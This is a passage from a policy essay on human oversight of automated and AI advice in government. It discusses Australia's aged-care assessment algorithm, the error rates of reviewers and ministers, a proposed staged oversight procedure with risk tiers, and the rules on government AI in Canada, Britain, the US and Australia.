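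Complaints grew quickly, and about 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026. That is few compared with the more than 200,000 assessments completed in the year before the new programme, but people often don't know how the tool reached its result, so many with a good case may not have asked. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. But providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, and the examples can't show how common errors are.

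On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill would let assessors depart from the result when it was wrong in their professional judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement had affected the outcome, and people assessed since November 2025 could ask for a fresh assessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, claimed this would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and lengthen waiting times by about five months. Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated.

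Allman-Payne argued that a high cost would prove her point, because it would mean the tool was saving money by giving people too little. But assessors who were too generous would also cost the government billions. In the review model's terms, the bill's supporters think *e* is large and assessors would catch many of the errors, while the government thinks *f* is large. Nobody has published a measurement of either. Independent clinicians could reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, which would at least give an estimate of *e*.

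Rae proposed a narrower solution, in which a delegate could refer a complex case to the head of the department, who could change the result. Rae expected this to affect only a small number of people.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and one on an independent body to audit such decisions. The department cited its trials and past assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier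 versions of the tool. His investigation did not test the accuracy of the clinical results.

He wanted the law to let delegates replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also doubted that the department had understood the legal framework it was creating, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee called in November for an immediate change in the law. The government instead expects to open its narrower route in January 2027 and has ordered an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

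### Ministers as reviewers

Aged-care assessors, like the participants in most of the experiments, judge many similar cases about individual people. A minister makes fewer, larger decisions. Her staff can check the data behind a recommendation, and the finance ministry will look for hidden costs. Opposition politicians and journalists have a strong motive to find mistakes. A health secretary deciding on epidemic measures should therefore notice many errors that a clerk with hundreds of cases a day would miss.

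Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose three people independently check each of the 1,000 recommendations, each with *d* = 20% and *f* = 2%, and a single objection is enough to reject a recommendation. They would catch about 49% of the bad recommendations but also reject almost 6% of the good ones, and total errors would rise from 50 to about 81. Reviewers are more useful when an objection leads to a closer look instead of an automatic rejection, as it usually does in ministries.

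Ministers also make fewer decisions, so it is harder for them to learn when the advice is wrong. If a minister receives 40 major recommendations a year and 5% are bad, she will see about two bad ones, and she may be in another job before anyone can tell which they were. An assessor sees enough cases to notice that the tool keeps underestimating the needs of people with dementia.

A minister may also come to believe that there is no alternative to an AI system's proposal. In *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, Tretter lists this presumption as one of the main dangers of such systems and warns that it can quickly lead to technocracy. The presumption can also become true in practice. If the ministry has prepared only the system's recommended budget, a minister who rejects it a week before the deadline has nothing to put in its place. In that case,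 rejecting a bad recommendation does not lead to a good decision, as the review model assumed it would.

Experiments with ministers are rare, but other politicians have been studied. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information about the performance of public services. The politicians tended to misread it when it conflicted with their existing views. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more evidence strengthened this tendency. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that ministers may show a political form of selective adherence, in which they are quick to find fault with recommendations they dislike and slow to question those that suit their party.

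The largest difference is that clinicians can in principle agree on how much help a person needs, whereas a minister's choice also depends on her values. If she accepts every forecast but rejects measure B because of the burden on the minority, nobody can tell from later hospital admissions whether she corrected an error or made one.

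## How oversight of automated advice to the executive could be organised

Results alone cannot show whether a minister chose well, so oversight has to start before she decides, by recording which values she applied, who tested the system and who argued against its proposal. Governments already use many of the necessary steps for other purposes, but none appears to combine them all for advice to ministers. They could do so in the following order. The cost estimates are rough because no government has tried the whole procedure.

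| Step | Who acts | Record left | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal mandate | Minister, or parliament for full automation | Signed order or statute | Drafting time |
| Impact assessment | Officials responsible for the policy | Published assessment | Weeks of staff time |
| Independent testing | Testers from outside the ministry and the supplier | Test report, including failures | Specialists' fees |
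| Public register | Ministry's chief analyst | An entry for each version of the system | Small, unless details are sensitive |
| Goals and weights | Minister | Dated statement | Political exposure |
| Options with uncertainty | Analysts | Options paper | A longer and less tidy briefing |
| First human view | Policy officials | Dated memo | Duplicated work |
| Opposing case | A second team | Written case for another option | Experienced staff |
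| Legal opinion | Independent lawyer | Signed opinion | Possible delay to a lawful measure |
| Decision | Minister | Published reasons | Less room to be vague |
| Audit and scrutiny | Auditors, parliament, courts | Reports, hearings, judgments | Auditors' and ministers' time |
| Expiry | Parliament | End date and renewal vote | A useful measure may lapse |

### Before the ministry uses a system

A mandate states which decisions a system may inform and who makes them. Without one, a ministry might buy a program to sort consultation replies and a year later be asking it which policy to adopt. Ordinary advice from a system, like an economist's memo, needs no statute, so a signed order from the minister would usually be enough.

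Full automation should require parliament's permission. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), Australian Senate committees reviewing clauses that authorise such automation ask whether the program would make discretionary decisions, and whether it might apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual judgement.

An impact assessment is meant to identify outcomes and groups that the designers overlooked. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. A version for policy advice would also need questions about who would bear the burden of each option and which of these people the data cover poorly. In Canada, the official responsible for the programme normally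 has to complete the assessment and may want the system running soon, so it would be safer to have another unit score the answers.

Independent testers could run the system on past decisions, including some that went badly. They would need many cases, because a system that makes no serious mistakes in 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A ministry that takes 40 major decisions a year would need two and a half years of records to supply 100 cases.

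The people who will oversee the system need testing too. Ben Green, who criticised oversight policies for giving false assurance, proposes a two-stage process. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only if they approve.

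One way to test human oversight is to plant errors in the advice and count how many the staff catch. If their true catch rate is 60%, a test with 20 planted errors has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so it could hardly distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 planted errors. An agency that handles benefit claims could manage this in a week, but a minister's office would have to use old files or invented cases. The test would cover only factual mistakes, because nobody can plant an error in a value judgement, such as how much an avoided hospital admission is worth.

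Finally, the ministry enters the system in a public register, with its purpose, supplier, version and test results. People like the scholars who lost their humanities grants could then look it up. Ministries may neglect the register unless doing so has consequences. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that Britain has made compliance with its own register part of the rules for approving departments' digital spending.

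### While officials prepare the advice

Before the system ranks the options, the minister writes down its goals, their weights and the limits that no option may break. This prevents her from presenting her values as a calculation or adjusting the weights until her favourite option wins. If she revises any of these after seeing the ranking, both versions stay on file.

A minister may not know how much she would pay to avoid one hospital admission. Officials can instead ask her about concrete choices, such as whether she would spend another 100 million euros to avoid 3,000 admissions, and work out a range from her answers. This is politically risky, because opponents will quote any price she puts on illness.

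The analysts return several options, including doing nothing, with a range for each forecast and the points at which the ranking would change. The UK government's *The AQuA Book* (2025), its guide to checking the analysis behind policy, is a good basis for this. This edition adds sections on uncertainty and "black box" models (Government Actuary's Department, *How we wrote the AQuA book*, 2025). According to The AQuA Book's *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, the commissioner who requests an analysis is responsible for accepting it as fit for purpose, and an assurer reviews the analyst's checks. One person is accountable for each role.

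Meanwhile, policy officials who have not seen the AI's output write down what they would do and why, to guard against automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Participants liked these designs least, so officials will probably look for ways around the step.

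The memo also lets auditors measure how far the advice moved people. Psychologists who study advice use a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

If officials first expect a measure to avoid 4,000 admissions, the system forecasts 8,000 and the final briefing gives 7,000, the officials have moved 3,000 of the 4,000 towards the system's forecast, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. One such figure means little, but over several years auditors could compare the average weight for forecasts that proved accurate with the average for those that did not. If the averages are the same, the officials are not distinguishing accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones.

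A second team then argues against the top-ranked option and for a specific alternative. Otherwise a minister who rejects the system's proposal may have nothing to put in its place. The team needs the same data and the right to run the system with other assumptions. It should also include people who really disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

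### Legal opinion, decision and review

A lawyer would need a post outside the ministry, a fixed term and the power to delay a measure to be harder to ignore than the lawyers who warned about Robodebt. Finland's Chancellor of Justice, an independent legal officer, comes close to this. The chancellor attends cabinet meetings and checks that decisions are lawful. If ministers ignore an objection, the chancellor records it in the minutes, but they can still go ahead.

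A stronger version would suspend the measure until a court had ruled or parliament had voted on it. An unelected lawyer could then block an elected government over a debatable point, so the statute could limit the power to suspend to plain defects, such as a missing legal power or the failure to hold a required inquiry. Where judges could reasonably disagree, such as on whether a burden is proportionate, the lawyer would only issue a warning. Automated checks might help to find defects, but a person would sign the opinion.

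The minister then decides in her own name and publishes her reasons. They should state what the system recommended, whether she followed it, and why the benefits justify the burdens. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that governments need systems they can audit, with "someone that can be held accountable who did what, when". The published reasons identify that person, and the dated file shows what she knew when she decided.

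Auditors can use that file to compare forecasts with results and to check whether the supplier changed the system. A parliamentary committee can question the minister about it, and a court can use it as evidence of whether she considered the right matters.

Both the measure and the permission to use the system should have an end date, because epidemics change and people stop questioning a system they have used for years. The Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) proposes such sunset clauses, along with periodic audits. Under English law, urgent public health regulations already lapse after 28 days, normally, unless both houses of parliament approve them.

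### What would happen to measure B

Measure B would get through the early steps, although the findings would make it look worse. Suppose a statute lets the health secretary restrict movement in particular areas, and an order lets her ministry use the ranking system. The impact assessment would show that most residents of the chosen districts belong to one minority. The testers might find that the predictor is least reliable in these districts, and replace the forecast of 8,000 avoided admissions with a range of 5,000 to 9,000.

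The minister's first chance to stop B is when she states her goals. If she rules out placing a heavier burden on an ethnic group without strong medical evidence, the system excludes B and ranks C, the voluntary measures, first. If she sets only a price of 100,000 euros per admission, B still ranks first with 500 million euros.

In that case the opposing team still has a chance. Suppose it proposes measure D, which offers testing and sick pay in the same districts but imposes no restrictions, and the predictor estimates that D would avoid 7,000 admissions at a cost of 280 million euros. D then scores 420 million, against 500 million for B. The minister would have to explain why a difference of 80 million, which she could hardly be sure exists, justifies confining thousands of people.

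If she still preferred B, the independent lawyer would probably stop it. The ranking does not show that infection rates explain the boundaries, or that anyone considered the effect on the minority. Because these inquiries are missing, the lawyer could suspend the measure without claiming to know how a court would balance health against freedom.

B could be resubmitted with better evidence. The lawyer might approve it with a warning if infections were ten times as common inside the boundaries as outside, D had failed, and officials would treat a wealthy district the same way. The minister would then publish her reasons, and the restrictions would lapse after 28 days unless parliament renewed them. If a compliant lawyer approved B without this evidence, only parliament and the courts could stop it.

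### Which decisions need the full procedure

Low-stakes decisions, such as adjusting the timing of traffic lights, should not need an opposing team. Canada already matches its requirements to the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes four levels, partly by how easily the effects can be reversed. In the 2023 version, a system may decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, where the effects are usually brief and reversible, but a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Before a system goes into use, the department's top official must approve it at level 3, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must do so at level 4.

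For executive decisions, two further factors matter as much as reversibility: the effect on rights and the breadth of the discretion.

| Tier | Reversibility | Effect on rights | Discretion | Example | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Officials can undo it in days | Slight | None or almost none | Raising a fee by the published inflation rate | Full automation, after testing and with a quick route to a human |
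| Middle | Undoing it takes months | Moderate | Some, within set criteria | Deciding which day-care services to inspect first | A named official decides from several options, and auditors check a sample |
| High | Hard or impossible to undo | Serious | Wide | Confining a district, passing a budget, abolishing a regulator | The full procedure |

The highest of the three ratings should determine the tier. Averaging them could put a measure that seriously restricted people's freedom in the middle tier because it lasted only a week.

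Officials also have to rate the total effect of a system rather than the effect of a single output. One mistaken benefit letter is easy to correct, but Robodebt sent out hundreds of thousands. A formula for home-care hours likewise belongs in the high tier when a government adopts it.

Full automation is defensible in the low tier, where a rule leaves almost nothing to judge, mistakes soon become visible and officials can reverse them. It may also be defensible where waiting for a human would be dangerous. The Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, closes automatically when a computer predicts that the water will rise too high. The political choice was the water level that triggers the closure, and people made it in advance, in public and with years to think about it. A government could automate other urgent measures in this way only if it could define the trigger just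 as precisely. A rule such as "Close the schools when the epidemic becomes serious" would leave the system to decide what counts as serious.

Somebody also has to settle disputes about tiers, since a ministry will be tempted to rate its own system too low. A cabinet committee like Canada's Treasury Board could do this. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That committee could take on the job, since its announced purpose is to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, but the announcement does not cover advice to ministers.

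### What existing and proposed rules cover

Few of the existing or proposed rules on government AI clearly reach a minister who chooses a general policy.

| Rules or proposal | Status | Do they reach advice on general policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | In force | Only if a department volunteers |
| Britain's transparency standard | Mandatory for central government | Rarely, except for tools that analyse consultations |
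| Britain's AQuA Book | Official guidance | Yes |
| US budget office rules | Issued in April 2025 | Sometimes |
| Australia's framework | Announced in July 2026 | Probably not |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Recommended in September 2026 | Possibly |
| Green's proposal | Academic | Adaptable, but hard to test |

Canada's directive covers advice as well as full automation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer if the decision directly affects a client's rights, privileges or interests. For systems that support policy decisions, the guide only encourages departments to consider complying. The directive also requires training for staff at the higher levels, but not proof that trained staff catch more errors, which Green would demand.

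The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) draws a similar boundary. Departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, but normally not of an analytical model that supports broad policy-making. The standard therefore excludes a forecast of total demand for a public service. It covers QCOVID, a model that estimated patients' risk from Covid-19, because the government used it to add people to the list of those advised to shield. It also covers tools that summarise consultation replies, such as Consult, because they process what members of the public wrote. A program that ranked epidemic measures would probably need no record, although it might affect far more people than Consult. The AQuA Book, a guide to good analysis, does cover such models, but it gives the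 public no right to be told about them.

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office. Its memorandum M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The definition is not limited to decisions about individuals, so a health department that closed districts because of an AI ranking might well have to comply. But it could try to avoid the rules by arguing that the ranking was only one consideration among several.

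Australia's plans are less definite. On 20 July 2026 the government published a list of AI safety priorities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government asked the attorney-general to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, promised in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* that a responsible person would always be in the chain of decision-making. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the earlier consultation concerned the delivery of government services, which suggests that policy advice will fall outside the framework.

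Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* on 7 September to press the government to act faster. The bill would create a mandatory framework of the kind the Robodebt inquiry recommended. It would require transparency, human oversight and a right of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. These safeguards would help a welfare recipient more than someone affected by a general policy.

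The British Joint Committee on Human Rights went further. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that its recommendations include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. A new independent body would test systems, order the withdrawal of dangerous ones and provide remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants a duty to disclose and explain AI systems that significantly affect "individuals, groups and communities". The words "groups" and "communities" matter for measure B because they could cover restrictions on a whole district.

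The government has not committed to an AI bill or the new body, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, and says it will keep the existing rules under review. Not all regulators favoured a single new body either. In Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said its main problem was money. Its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut. If the government added the duties in the procedure without funding them, the audits would probably be very brief.

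### Delay in emergencies

In an epidemic where cases double every three days, no minister could responsibly wait two weeks for the oversight procedure to finish. Cases would rise by about 26% during a one-day delay and about 25-fold during a two-week delay.

A ministry can do much of the work before the emergency. In a quiet year, it can get its mandate, complete the assessment, test the system and train the opposing team, and the minister can set provisional weights and limits. Once the epidemic starts, officials might write their first view in an hour, and the second team and the lawyer could report within a day.

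If a day is too long to wait, the minister can start with the least intrusive measure that would help. In the example, she could introduce C's sick pay and voluntary precautions at once while the lawyer examined B. This would lead to some avoidable admissions if B turned out to be both lawful and more effective. A statute could let her impose stricter measures immediately for a few days, provided the missing steps were completed before any renewal. Governments often renew emergency measures, so even the first renewal should require the full file.

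### Rubber-stamping

An oversight process with twelve steps can easily become twelve sign-offs without anyone properly checking the advice. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the Joint Committee on Human Rights' conclusion that a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the output properly. Adding more people with the same limitations would spread the blame without improving the scrutiny.

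Several steps in the procedure require more than a signature. An official has to write down a view before seeing the system's advice, and the second team has to propose a workable alternative. These steps are harder to fake than an approval, though no longer very hard, because an official in a hurry can ask a language model to write the memo. Auditors could question a few officials in person about what they wrote. They could also occasionally plant errors in the advice, as long as they removed them before the minister decided.

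The tiers also help here, because people who examine five important recommendations a month can take each one seriously, which they could not do with five hundred.

### Secrecy in security matters

A government cannot publish everything about a system that helps it plan a military operation. But the need for secrecy is a weak reason to skip the testing, the opposing case or the legal opinion, because people with security clearance can do this work in private.

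Canada excludes national security systems from its directive on automated decision-making, but its guide still advises departments to meet every requirement that would not harm security. Under the British algorithmic transparency standard, a department should normally replace sensitive details with a broader description. It should publish nothing only in the rare cases where it cannot admit that a tool exists. The British Ministry of Defence publishes a list of the models it considers critical to its business.

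A closed review is weaker than an open one, because the reviewers may come to share the ministry's outlook and nobody outside can tell whether they asked hard questions. A parliamentary committee with access to secret papers should therefore see the whole file, and the minister should have to tell the committee each time she withholds a record. The secrecy could also expire, so that historians at least find out what the system advised.

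### Dependence on suppliers

A ministry may follow the whole procedure and still depend on a company that can raise its prices or change the model overnight. Bryson says that outages, sudden model changes and suppliers' leverage could change a government's decisions. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the Open Rights Group puts the British public sector's AI contracts at about 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and warns that departments risk being locked in to a few large American companies. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but lock-in is also a familiar problem with other government software.

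The best time to arrange oversight of an AI system is before signing the contract for it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments that use proprietary software in automated decisions to keep every released version, retain the right to test the software, and be able to let outside auditors examine it. For advice to ministers, the contract should also fix the version of the model, because tests of one version are poor evidence of how a later one will behave.

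Companies that rent out their most capable language models over the internet may refuse to give the ministry a copy. The ministry could then use an open-weight model, which it can download and keep, though that model might perform worse. Or it could rely on a company's hosted model for minor work but not for decisions in the high tier.

The ministry should also be able to manage without the system. Once a year, officials could prepare one major decision without it, including the forecasts. The exercise would take a few weeks of work and would show whether the ministry still had anyone who could write the options paper if the supplier withdrew its model the day before a budget.
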